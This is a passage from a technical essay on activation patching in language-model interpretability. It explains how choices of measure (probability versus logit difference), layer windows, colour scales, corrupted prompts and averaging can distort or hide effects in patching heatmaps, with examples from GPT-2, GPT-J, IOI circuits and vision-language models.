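Relative changes in probability exaggerate peaks even more. Zhang and Nanda repeated an experiment on arithmetic in GPT-J using a measure by Stolfo and colleagues, which mainly reflects the rise in the right answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. They found an extremely pronounced peak when they corrupted the prompt by replacing the numbers, because the right answer's probability was usually tiny in that run. From a starting probability of 0.001, raising the right answer's logit by 2 gives a relative change of about 6, while raising it by 4 gives about 51, so doubling the effect on the logit makes the score about eight times as high.

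Probability can also fail to reveal an effect of patching. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) traced the answer "Seattle" in six Pythia models, and only the largest, with 12 billion parameters, gave a meaningful result. The smaller models gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even in the clean run, so there was nothing to restore. The logit difference between "Seattle" and another city might still have changed between the clean and corrupted runs.

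### Thresholds and ceilings

Accuracy turns the gradual rise in the table into a single step at layer 14. Rank-based measures also jump each time the answer moves above another token. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that one contributor among many can then appear to be the only one that matters, because it happens to push the model over the threshold. They recommend continuous measures when searching for components. Accuracy can be the better choice when testing a whole proposed circuit, since the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

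Once every patch in a range of layers crosses the threshold, the scores are nearly equal and the position of the peak is almost arbitrary. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They replaced the last token's residual stream with the one from a prompt whose number gave the opposite result, and chose the layer where this changed the answer most often. In Qwen3-8B, at least 95% of answers changed from layer 23 until the layers where the model settles on the answer word, so a difference of a single question decided which layer scored highest. The top-scoring layer was 27 in English, 25 in Hindi, Indonesian and Tamil, and 23 in Chinese and Sinhala.

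A second patch gave a clearer result. Its source prompt also swapped the two answers in the rule, so the number failed the test but the right answer was still "dog". This patch changes the answer to "cat" only if the patched state holds the result of the test but not yet the answer word. Its effect peaked at layer 23 in all six languages. At the layer the original selection rule had picked for Tamil, the second patch changed 57% of answers, just below the 60% threshold Thavarasa and Sukumar had set in advance. They attribute this failure to how they picked the layer, not to Tamil.

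Log-probability has no threshold, but it cannot rise above 0. In the table, the first four steps raise it by 3.3 and the last four by only 0.7, although the logit difference rises by 4 in each half. In a plot of log-probabilities, little would seem to happen after layer 14.

Heimersheim and Nanda show all these effects in one patching experiment, in which GPT-2 medium completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The answer's rank jumps around layer 15, as its logit passes those of the last competing tokens. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference becomes a jump in probability. The log-probability levels off after layer 17 and the probability after layer 18. The layer where the answer appears to emerge can therefore change with the measure plotted.

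### Damage that looks like restoration

The logit difference has no threshold or ceiling, but it can rise for the wrong reason. In the run on "The Louvre is in", the model gives "Paris" a much higher logit than "Rome". A patch that only disrupts the model's state may make the two logits equal. The logit difference then rises from −4 to 0, and the restoration score is 0.5 even though the patch added no information about Rome.

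A real model assigns probabilities to all the tokens in its vocabulary, and those probabilities would show the damage. Suppose "Paris" had a probability of 60% before the patch and "Rome" about 1.1%. If the patch makes all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens equally likely, each city gets 0.002%. The restoration score rises to 0.5 even though the probability of "Rome" falls by a factor of about 500. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits or log-probabilities of both answers separately.

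Thavarasa and Sukumar guard against this kind of damage by counting a changed answer only if "dog" and "cat" together keep at least 30% of the probability. With this filter, patching in a random vector of matching length as a control changed only about 2% of answers. They also report a graded score based on the logit difference. The same filter would be useful for graded scores, since a patch can raise those without changing the answer.

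### Two measures of the same facts

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of measure matters for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They built 145 pairs of equal-length prompts from Meng and colleagues' data, for example pairing "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. On average, the model gave the right answer a probability of 49.0% and a logit 6.85 higher than the other prompt's answer.

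They restored MLP outputs five layers at a time at every token position, once with token replacement and once with Gaussian noise on the subject. They then added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided this by the corresponding sum for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
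| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token stands out much more when probability is the measure, with either form of corruption. With noise, switching between the two measures even changes whether the last subject token or the middle ones have the larger total. Zhang and Nanda saw the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

The shape of the probability curve could produce such a reversal by itself. Suppose one patch at the last subject token raises the logit difference from −4 to −1, while six separate patches at middle tokens each raise it by 0.65, for a total of 3.9. The ratio of the first effect to the sum of the other six is 0.77 in logit difference. In probability, the first patch adds 25 percentage points and the other six add less than 10 in total, so the ratio is 2.6.

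The logit difference also rises when patching lowers the wrong answer's logit, which may account for some of the gap. Under token replacement, "Kyoto" is a natural choice for the wrong answer because it is the right answer to the corrupted prompt. Noise doesn't supply a wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the paired prompt's answer there too, although nothing about the noised run makes "Kyoto" particularly likely.

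Meng and colleagues corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect in probability, a combination that has a ratio of 1.74 here. Part of the last subject token's prominence in the well-known plots comes from measuring in probability. The ratios do not show that this token is unimportant, and Zhang and Nanda used different prompts and smaller windows than Meng and colleagues.

The choice of measure seems to matter less for the strongest components. Zhang and Nanda also patched a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. With token replacement, they identified seven combinations of head and position using the logit difference, but only two using probability. Those two were among the seven, and they appeared under every measure and form of corruption.

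Sun and colleagues found even closer agreement in Llama-3.1-8B on the task of writing in capitals. They replaced their measure of internal states with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two runs give to all tokens. The heatmaps for heads and neurons remained nearly identical. They compared the heatmaps by eye on one task, so the result doesn't show that weaker components would keep their ranks.

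### An opposing head that probability misses

The IOI circuit includes two heads that lower the logit of the correct name, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11. Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching one head at a time would find them. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. They averaged over 500 sentences and corrupted each by replacing the second "John" with "Mary".

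Both heads stood out when the measure was logit difference, but only one did when it was probability. The head in layer 11 was missed. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03. No patch could lower that by more than 0.03, since a probability can't be negative. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the cutoff for detection, two standard deviations below the mean, was −0.027. The head in layer 11 had an effect of −0.022, which didn't reach the cutoff.

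Taken at face value, this effect means that the probability of "Mary" fell from 0.03 to 0.008, a drop of 2.2 percentage points, or about 1.3 logits. From a starting probability of 0.5, the same drop in logits would have lowered the probability by 29 percentage points.

With noise as the corruption, the probability of "Mary" was 0.13 before patching. This left more room for it to fall, and measuring probability revealed both opposing heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the starting probability was only 0.0005. Measuring probability then revealed neither head, but measuring the logit difference still could. A probability plot may therefore have no negative cells only because the corruption left almost no probability for an opposing head to reduce.

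### Restoring several layers at once

In window patching, which Meng and colleagues used for their MLP and attention plots, a researcher restores several adjacent layers at once and plots the result at the middle one. With a window of three, the cell for layer 15 shows the effect of restoring layers 14, 15 and 16 together.

Patching a window of layers changes the heatmap even if the layers' effects are purely additive. If only one MLP has an effect, a window of ten gives ten neighbouring rows the same high score. If ten adjacent MLPs each score 0.05, the window that covers them all scores 0.5, and readers may credit the layer at its centre with ten times its own effect.

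A fairer comparison for a window is the sum of its layers' separate effects. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs in GPT-2 XL one at a time at the last subject token and added the results over each window, so that the value for layer 4 was the sum for layers 2 to 6. Single layers gave only a weak peak, around layer 15. With noise and probability, the window peaks in the middle layers were higher than the peaks of the summed effects by these factors:

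| Window size | Window peak divided by summed peak |
|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

The probability curve could account for some of this. If five MLPs each add 0.5 to a logit difference of −4, patching each one alone raises the probability by about 1.1 percentage points, for a sum of 5.7. Patching all five together adds 2.5 to the logit difference and raises the probability by 16.4 points, which is 2.9 times that sum even though the effects on the logits are additive. But the curve can't explain all of it, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a window peak at least 20% higher than the summed peak across the combinations of measure, corruption and window size they tried.

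They suggest two explanations for the remaining difference. The first is that using a window inflates the score. When only one layer is clean, its neighbours still receive mostly corrupted input, and their corrupted outputs may cancel part of what the clean layer contributes. A window overwrites the neighbours too, so its score includes the benefit of blocking corrupted information. The second is that the layers compute something together, such as a large boost to the right answer that no single layer can produce.

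Both explanations involve an interaction between layers, so a high ratio is consistent with either. One could test between them by restoring a single MLP while setting the other MLPs in the window to their average outputs over many unrelated prompts. This would remove the corrupted information without adding clean information about the subject. If restoring the single MLP then had nearly the window's full effect, interference would be the better explanation. If the effect stayed small, the model would probably need the clean outputs of several layers. The averages could also cause some disruption, so the baseline should be the same replacement without the restored MLP.

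Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers, using windows only if the effects are small, and interpreting the result as the joint effect of the window. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) follows much of this advice. Single-layer patches had only marginal effects, but the important cells often formed rectangles, so the paper patched two-by-two blocks of cells. It avoided larger blocks because they might inflate the plot, and found that different sizes generally preserved the same pattern. But it chose the block size after seeing the single-cell plot, so the clarity of the final plot is not independent evidence that the model works in such blocks.

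Restoring a window of layers is also not always necessary or sufficient to find important states. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) added noise to the image tokens and to part of the text in questions about pictures. Restoring MLP or attention layers revealed no important states, even with a window of ten layers. With the paper's own version of tracing, restoring single early MLP layers was enough to reveal them.

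Windowed patching is most convincing when it gives the same main result as single-layer patching. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) studied how two vision-language models read values from bar charts. They patched the residual stream at selected parts of the image or the question, first at single layers and then in windows of two and four. The windows generally gave higher scores, partly because they keep the patched positions clean for more layers while other positions read from them. But with or without windows, the effect of patching the chart's legend faded in earlier layers than the effects of patching the bar or the axis. That order supports a claim about relative depth, which is safer than a claim based on the size of the window scores.

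### Incomplete windows at the edges

A window can't extend beyond the first or last layer, so the outermost rows restore fewer layers than the rest. Hase and colleagues note that in GPT-J, with a window of ten, the cell for layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5, while the cell for layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10. If each of the first ten MLPs scored 0.05 on its own and the effects added up, layer 1 would score 0.25 and layer 5 would score 0.5, even though their MLPs had equal effects.

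In the 28-layer network, many individual facts had their highest score at layer 5 or layer 24. With smaller windows, these clusters of peaks moved towards layers 1 and 28. Hase and colleagues attribute this mainly to the incomplete windows at the ends of the network. A peak half a window's width from either end is therefore suspect. Leaving out the incomplete windows avoids the problem, but single-layer patches are then the only evidence about the outermost layers.

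### Colour scales and companion plots

Plotting software often stretches each panel's colours from its lowest to its highest value. The brightest cell then looks equally bright whether it scores 0.8 or 0.02, and a panel of random fluctuations can appear to have a peak. Panels meant for comparison need the same colour scale. To make negative scores recognisable, the neutral colour has to mark zero and the scale has to extend equally far on both sides.

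Even a shared color scale can mislead if a few cells dominate it. Zhang and Nanda point out that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. In their plots with a window of five layers, this produces large effects in the first three layers. A peak in the middle layers looks pale if those early layers set the top of the scale, but prominent if the plot leaves them out. Setting the scale by the middle layers is reasonable if the caption gives the values that exceed it.

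Rescaling each curve separately can also change the size of the difference between them. Niu and colleagues compared patches to the part of a bar that had changed height with patches to the legend. Patches to the bar scored 0.058 higher on average across all layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they divided each curve by its value in the first layer, to measure how well the effect lasted, the difference grew to 0.169. In InternVL3.5-8B, the difference barely changed, from 0.251 to 0.259. Niu and colleagues report both versions because the raw curves mix how much a patch restores at the start with how long its effect lasts.

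Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating many measures for every patch, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree. A useful set of panels would show the restoration score based on logit difference, the change in each of the two answers' log-probabilities, and the probability of the right answer. The two log-probability panels show when a patch only damages the model, and the probability panel shows whether the model would give the right answer. Printing the unpatched values also lets readers see how large an effect was possible. Hase and colleagues do this for a grid on the Space Needle, where the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noised one.

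When several layers are patched together as a window, the single-layer effects, their sums over each window and the joint effects are best shown side by side, with the sums and joint effects on the same scale. If only the joint effects have a clear peak, the peak is evidence about a group of layers, not about the layer labelling its central row in particular.

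## Why every effect belongs to one pair of prompts

Changing the corrupted prompt can change the heatmap, even if the model, clean prompt and measure stay the same. A state that is the same in both runs scores 0, no matter how much the model relies on it.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of", which a model should complete with "Germany", and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which it should complete with "America". To give either answer, a model may have to recognise that the sentence is about a political leader and prepare to name a country. Components that do only this behave the same way on both prompts, so their cells stay blank, and only components that treat Merkel and Biden differently have bright cells.

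### Two errors about blank and bright cells

For a small change, the effect of patching a state *a* is approximately

$$\Delta LD \approx \nabla_a LD \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

This is the approximation behind attribution patching. The gradient measures how strongly the logit difference depends on the state, and the term in brackets measures how much the state differs between the runs. A cell can be blank because either one is close to zero. People who take a blank cell to mean that the component is uninvolved assume that the gradient is the one close to zero.

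Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of every country in both runs. Patching this head gives a score of 0. Replacing its output with zeros would remove the 3, but the logit of "Germany" minus the logit of "America" would not change. To detect this head, a researcher needs both an ablation and a different measure, such as the logit of "Germany" minus the logit of "the".

Zhang and Nanda consider a similar head, which raises the logits of all names in the IOI task, and see its absence from logit-difference results as an advantage of that metric. This is reasonable for studying how the model chooses between two names, but leaving out the head would be a serious omission in a study of how the model comes to produce a name at all.

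The opposite error is to read a bright cell as evidence that a component matters for the whole task. A head that scores 0.8 on the Merkel and Biden pair might respond only to German surnames and have no effect on "Emmanuel Macron is the leader of". One would have to test many leaders before calling it a head for recalling which country somebody leads.

Other changes to the same sentence reveal other components. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an Italian translation to find where the model represents the language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" to find what determines which fact it retrieves. Replacing "leader" with "wife" in the Merkel sentence would keep the person the same but change the answer from a country to her husband's name, so components that prepare a country name should now differ between the runs.

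### Six versions of one IOI sentence

The clean IOI sentence is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", with the answer "Mary". The table lists corruptions that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, giving only the names in order:

| Names in the corrupted sentence | Expected answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | Where the model represents which names occur |
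| John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and at which position it stands |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| John, Mary, Alice | None is clearly right | Whether a name occurs twice at all |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None is clearly right | Everything relevant to the task |

In "Mary, John, Mary", the answer is the second name, as in the clean sentence. A patch therefore can't transfer "the answer is the second name", because both runs already have that in common. (Heimersheim and Nanda describe this corruption as moving the names while keeping their roles. Their example does the reverse, since Mary is now the one who gives.)

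The sentence "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" swaps the positions of the names but keeps their roles. The answer is still "Mary", so the gap between the runs is close to zero and the restoration score is useless. Plotting the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" instead makes the pair informative. If a state from the clean run carries "the answer is the second name", copying it into this sentence should make the model answer "John", which is wrong for both prompts. If the state carries the name "Mary", the answer should stay the same. Hindupur and colleagues relied on the same kind of prediction when they expected a successful patch to produce 33.

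### Different heads from different corrupted names

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of corrupted token matters in GPT-2 small. In one experiment they corrupted only the second "John". In another they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", leaving the second "John" alone. They patched every head in turn and applied their cutoff of two standard deviations. With logit difference as the measure, they found these heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described:

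| Corrupted names | Corruption | Name mover heads found (of 3) | S-inhibition heads found (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Replaced with "Mary" | 1 | 3 |
| Second "John" | Gaussian noise | 1 | 3 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Replaced with random names | 3 | 0 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Gaussian noise | 3 | 0 |

They also tried probability and KL divergence. When the second "John" was corrupted, no combination of corruption method and measure found more than one name mover. When the other two names were corrupted, five of the six combinations found all three name movers, and the sixth, token replacement measured by probability, found one.

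It makes sense that the S-inhibition heads, which pass on the name to avoid, disappear. In a corrupted sentence with the names Alice, Bob and John, patching these heads can at most steer the name movers from one of these names to another. The name movers can't copy "Mary" because it isn't in the sentence. Only a patch that brings "Mary" to the last token can restore it, and patching the name movers does that.

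The missing name movers are harder to explain, because their output changes with either corruption. When the second "John" becomes "Mary", they copy "John" instead of "Mary". Zhang and Nanda's general explanation is that different corruptions trace different information. The detection threshold may also contribute. A single S-inhibition head influences several name movers, so patching it can have a large effect, and a few large effects raise the standard deviation and therefore the threshold for every other head. If so, the two missed name movers did have an effect in this contrast, and a plot would show it as a faint colour.

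Someone who ran only the second experiment would conclude that the model copies a name but has no mechanism for avoiding the repeated one. The two experiments together find six of the seven heads.

### What noise changes besides the subject

Researchers who corrupt a prompt with Gaussian noise don't need to find a comparable prompt, but the choice between noise and token replacement also affects the heatmap. Zhang and Nanda found that factual-recall peaks for GPT-2 XL's MLPs at the last subject token were two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that hardly stood out with token replacement, whichever measure they used.

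Noise creates a wider contrast between the two runs, which may explain part of this. "The Eiffel Tower" and "The Colosseum" are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so MLPs that recognise a landmark do much the same in both runs. Noise disrupts that recognition too, and patching can then restore it. Noise may also make the model malfunction, since it produces embeddings that never occurred in training. A third corrupted prompt would help to separate these explanations. It could replace the landmark with ordinary words of the same token length that name no place, such as "my old teapot". If the peak were then nearly as high as it is with noise, the wider contrast would be the better explanation.

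Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise makes the model malfunction, and they looked for evidence of this in the IOI task. On 500 clean sentences, an average of 0.58 of the name movers' attention went to the right name. With token replacement, the two names exchanged roles. With noise on the second "John", attention to the right name fell to 0.26, and the other name got 0.21.

This split is weaker evidence of malfunction than it looks. If the model can't detect which name occurs twice, nothing favors either one, so a working mechanism might split its attention this way. The sentence with the names John, Mary and Alice would be a useful comparison, because it has no repeated name and no noise.

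In a more convincing follow-up experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored the values of the S-inhibition heads. With token replacement, this restored the logit difference completely (a score of 1.04) and nearly restored the attention pattern. With noise, the score was 0.49 and the attention stayed disturbed, evidently because corrupted information still reached the name movers by other routes.

Noise also gave one head's effect the wrong sign. Head 10 of layer 0 helps with the task by detecting, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. With noise, patching in its clean output appeared to harm performance. The head takes the noised embedding directly as input, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

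The results were even less stable for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda either replaced 45 with 01 or added noise to it. Token replacement picked out five heads when they measured effects by logit difference, and noise picked out eight, but only three heads appeared in both lists. With noise, head 1 of layer 6 appeared to hurt the model when measured by logit difference but help it when measured by probability.

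Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated, and noise doesn't always give a sharper peak than token replacement. They gave GPT-J two worked arithmetic problems and a third to complete, corrupted both numbers in the third, and patched single MLP layers at the last token. For addition and subtraction, token replacement gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. So we can't correct Meng and colleagues' plots by dividing them by a standard factor.

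Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible and using noise only when no comparable tokens exist or the prompts can't be aligned. Anyone who uses noise should report how strong it was. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer, which leaves little for a patch to restore.

### Swapping letters or swapping answers

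In an ordinary multiple-choice question, the first option is always A, so a state that carries "the first option is right" looks the same as one that carries "the answer is A". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) separated the two with one contrast in which the correct option and a wrong one exchanged letters, and another in which they exchanged texts.

A typical prompt states that an object is white and asks for its colour, with "white" as option A. Wong and colleagues patched the state at the line break after each affected option. A clean state could go either to the option with the same text or to the option with the same letter. They patched the whole state or only one direction in it, which they had trained to indicate whether an option is correct. The scores measure how far the logit of the clean answer's letter recovered:

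| What they patched | Matched by | Llama-3.2-3B, letters exchanged | Llama-3.2-3B, texts exchanged | Qwen3-8B, letters exchanged | Qwen3-8B, texts exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | Text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| One direction | Letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole state | Text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole state | Letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

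One result holds for both contrasts in both models. Patching the single direction works when the letters match but fails when the texts match. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the state is tied to the letter.

But the difference between the prompts suggests a simpler explanation. "White" is the correct option in both, so its state should have nearly the same value along the correctness direction in both runs, and patching that value changes almost nothing. Option A is correct in one prompt and wrong in the other, so patching there gives a wrong option the value of a correct one. The scores are good evidence that later layers use this direction to choose an answer, but they would look much the same if the direction had no special connection to letters.

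The results for the whole state are less consistent. Wong and colleagues write that patches matched by text are substantially more effective when the texts move. This is true for Llama, at 0.70 against 0.18, but in Qwen the patches matched by letter did better, at 0.91 against 0.71.

They also patched a small subspace that indicates which option wins. Patching it at the end of the option list had a negligible effect, while patching it just before the answer had a large one, again with both contrasts. We would expect the late effect in any model, but the missing early effect is a real result. A linear classifier could decode the winning option from the state at the end of the list, yet copying that information did not change the answer.

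### A blue strawberry in both directions

The choice of which run to call clean is sometimes arbitrary. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models images of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry in the image is or what colour strawberries usually are. Each answer is correct for its own question. They kept the cases where a model answered both questions correctly, then patched states at the last token in both directions between the two runs.

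Copying states from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed at least half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than copying in the other direction. A direction tends to reach half earlier when it has a smaller margin to overcome. The five models gave the remembered colour in only 18 to 56% of all such conflicts, so its margin may have been small even when they answered correctly. The restoration scores, which divide by the same gap in both directions, show the same order, so margins are probably not the whole explanation. On a second dataset, the order held in four of the five models. In LLaVA-NeXT, where the difference had been 19 layers, both directions reached half at the same layer.

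Lietzow and colleagues then selected the heads with the strongest effects, including those that opposed the patched answer. These made up 2.5 to 4.8% of each model's heads. To check the result, they repeated the selection with a different contrast, in which they kept the question fixed and changed the image from the recoloured object to the original. The important layers were again in the second half of each network. The selected group was about as small as before, and 61% of its heads had also been selected with the first contrast.

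What the heads do changed much more. The table shows how often each type of answer changed when Lietzow and colleagues set the outputs of the promoting heads, those that favour the patched answer, to zero:

| Model | Heads from changing the question: remembered / seen | Heads from changing the image: remembered / seen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
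| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% / 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% / 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% / 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

Zeroing the heads from the first contrast destroyed remembered answers and left seen ones nearly intact, which is the paper's main finding. When the heads from the second contrast were zeroed, three of the five models lost more seen answers than remembered ones. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that both contrasts show seen answers to be more robust, because even 40.6% is well below 68%. But those two percentages come from different sets of heads. The comparison supports the claim that they found no group of heads whose removal destroys most seen answers, but not the broader claim that the heads found by patching generally serve memory more than vision.

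The second dataset's images show oddities such as a cube-shaped watermelon. The procedure recovered most of the same promoting heads, from 20 of 24 in LLaVA-NeXT to all 12 in the larger PaliGemma, so the heads are not specific to colours. But the prompts in each pair again differed in their question, so the heads may still be specific to the difference between "here" and "usually". Lietzow and colleagues propose combining each question with each image, to test whether conflicts have an effect beyond the separate effects of question and image.

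### The same task in another format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, varied the format of a task. Their clean prompts contain examples of a relation, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", followed by a word for the model to match. The corrupted prompts pair the words in the examples wrongly, which removes the relation. They used seven relations, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English.

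In Llama 3.1 70B, they took each head's average output from clean prompts in one format and patched it into corrupted prompts in another:

| From | Into | Largest average rise in the right answer's probability | Heads shared with the original top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
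| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

Some of the important heads were the same throughout, including head 18 of layer 31, which was in the top five every time. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that these heads drive the task in all formats. That conclusion is generous for patches from open questions into multiple choice, where the best head raised the probability by only one or two percentage points.

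The heads' output also depends on the prompt format. For the same relation, the function vector (the summed output of the top heads) from open questions was nearly orthogonal to the one from multiple-choice questions. A head can therefore hold the same rank in both formats but carry different information in each.

Opiełka and colleagues also found heads whose outputs are similar whenever the relation is the same, even if the format differs. None of the five heads that showed this most strongly ever ranked in the top five by patching, but that doesn't mean they have no influence on the answer.

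These heads did have an effect in another kind of prompt. When a prompt mixed examples of antonyms with translations into French and ended in "salty", the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Opiełka and colleagues added ten times the summed output of these heads from multiple-choice antonym prompts, which raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points. The function vector from the same prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. They suggest that the format-independent heads can strengthen a relation already present in the prompt but can't restore one that the corruption has removed. If so, these heads' cells are blank because the corrupted prompt lacks the relation. Because the output was multiplied by ten, the experiment doesn't show how much the model uses these heads without amplification.

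### States that no prompt produces

Even when both prompts in a pair are natural, the patched run usually puts the model in a state that no ordinary sentence would produce. For example, if a researcher copies the state at "Colosseum" after layer 15 into the run on "The Louvre is in", the landmark's position contains information about Rome while the last token may already contain information about Paris.

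Cells whose values are known in advance don't have this problem, because patching them reproduces the result of an unpatched run. The mixtures occur in the cells in between, which are the ones worth measuring.

Suppose a head in layer 20 responds when two positions carry conflicting information about the country, and then raises the logit of the city implied by the information at the landmark's position. It does nothing on either unpatched prompt. In the patched run it pushes the answer towards "Rome", so the cell shows a large effect partly because of a mechanism that plays no role in how the model normally completes the sentence.

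Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied how often interventions produce states outside the range that a model normally visits. They first proved that patches can do this when they copy only some coordinates of a state. For example, if all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. The same can happen with almost any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates.

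They then measured the distance between natural and altered states for three methods: shifting a state along an average difference, replacing it with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites states in terms of a few active features), and swapping learned directions. All three methods produced states that were farther from natural states than natural states are from each other. The measurements did not include plain patching of a whole vector, which copies each vector from a real run. The copied vector is therefore natural on its own, although its combination with the other positions is not.

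An unnatural state isn't always a problem. If a change *v* lies in a direction that the next weight matrix *W* ignores, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and everything computed from that product stays the same. More generally, Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it leaves the behaviour in question unchanged. It may still matter for a claim about a layer in between, where the altered state can look different before its effect cancels out.

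Pernicious divergences activate pathways that natural inputs don't activate. Grant and colleagues constructed synthetic examples in which such a pathway produces the behaviour that the researcher's hypothesis predicts, so the experiment appears to succeed. In other examples, the altered state changes the model's behaviour on untested inputs. These examples show that a correct answer after a patch isn't enough to establish that the model reached it in its usual way, but Grant and colleagues don't claim that published results are wrong for this reason.

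One remedy they tried was a training penalty that keeps altered states close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence for learned directions without reducing accuracy. Plain patching has no training step where a penalty could be added, but researchers can check what happens after the patch, as Zhang and Nanda did when they looked at where the name movers attended. If later heads in the patched run attend as they do on ordinary prompts, the score is easier to trust. If a head is active in the patched run but inactive in both unpatched runs, its contribution needs a separate test, such as severing it as Meng and colleagues severed the MLPs.

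### Choosing contrasts for a claim

Suppose the claim is that the state at the landmark in layer 15 carries the landmark's city. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" is a good start, but the landmarks differ in more than their city. A useful control is to compare "The Louvre is a" with "The Sorbonne is a", where the answers are "museum" and "university" but both places are in Paris. The state at "Louvre" is the same in both sentences about the Louvre, because causal masking prevents it from depending on the words that follow. If that state carried only the city, the cell would be bright in the first comparison and blank in the control. If the cell is bright in both, the state carries something more, perhaps the identity of the landmark.

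One contrast with a clear effect is enough to show that a component takes part in a task, provided that the claim names the contrast. Showing that a component takes no part requires much more evidence. The contrasts should change each thing the task depends on in turn, which in IOI includes the names, their order and whether one is repeated. Ablating the component should also have no clear effect on a measure that could detect one. The head that raises all countries shows why the choice of measure matters. Even then, a backup head may hide the component's role.

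Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts between prompts for exploration and wide ones for testing a complete circuit. A narrow contrast makes it easier to tell what a component tracks. It also makes denoising more sensitive, because a single patch has less to restore. If all three names differ between the prompts, restoring the information about which name to avoid has little effect while the names themselves are still wrong. A wide contrast is useful for testing a complete circuit because a circuit that omits the part handling names would fail the test.

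Claims that go beyond the wording of one template need to be tested on other templates and formats. A new dataset with the same contrast can show whether an effect extends to other subject matter, but finding out what else the component does requires a new contrast. Plots for different contrasts should be kept separate, because combining them could hide a head that is bright in only one.

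## Patterns that exist only in the average

Most published heatmaps average hundreds of grids, one for each pair of prompts. Even when all the pairs share the same contrast, the averaged grid can show a process that the model doesn't follow on any single pair.

### What a mean leaves out

Suppose a researcher patches MLP outputs at the landmark's last token for many pairs like the Colosseum and the Louvre. The table gives two invented results:

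| Result | Prompts | Score at layer 5 | Score at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process | All | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two processes | One half | 0.8 | 0 |
| Two processes | Other half | 0 | 0.8 |

Two different sets of per-prompt results can give the same averaged heatmap, with 0.4 at both layer 5 and layer 20. The heatmap looks like a two-stage process in which layer 5 does part of the computation and layer 20 continues it. That may be right for one set, but in the other no prompt uses both layers.

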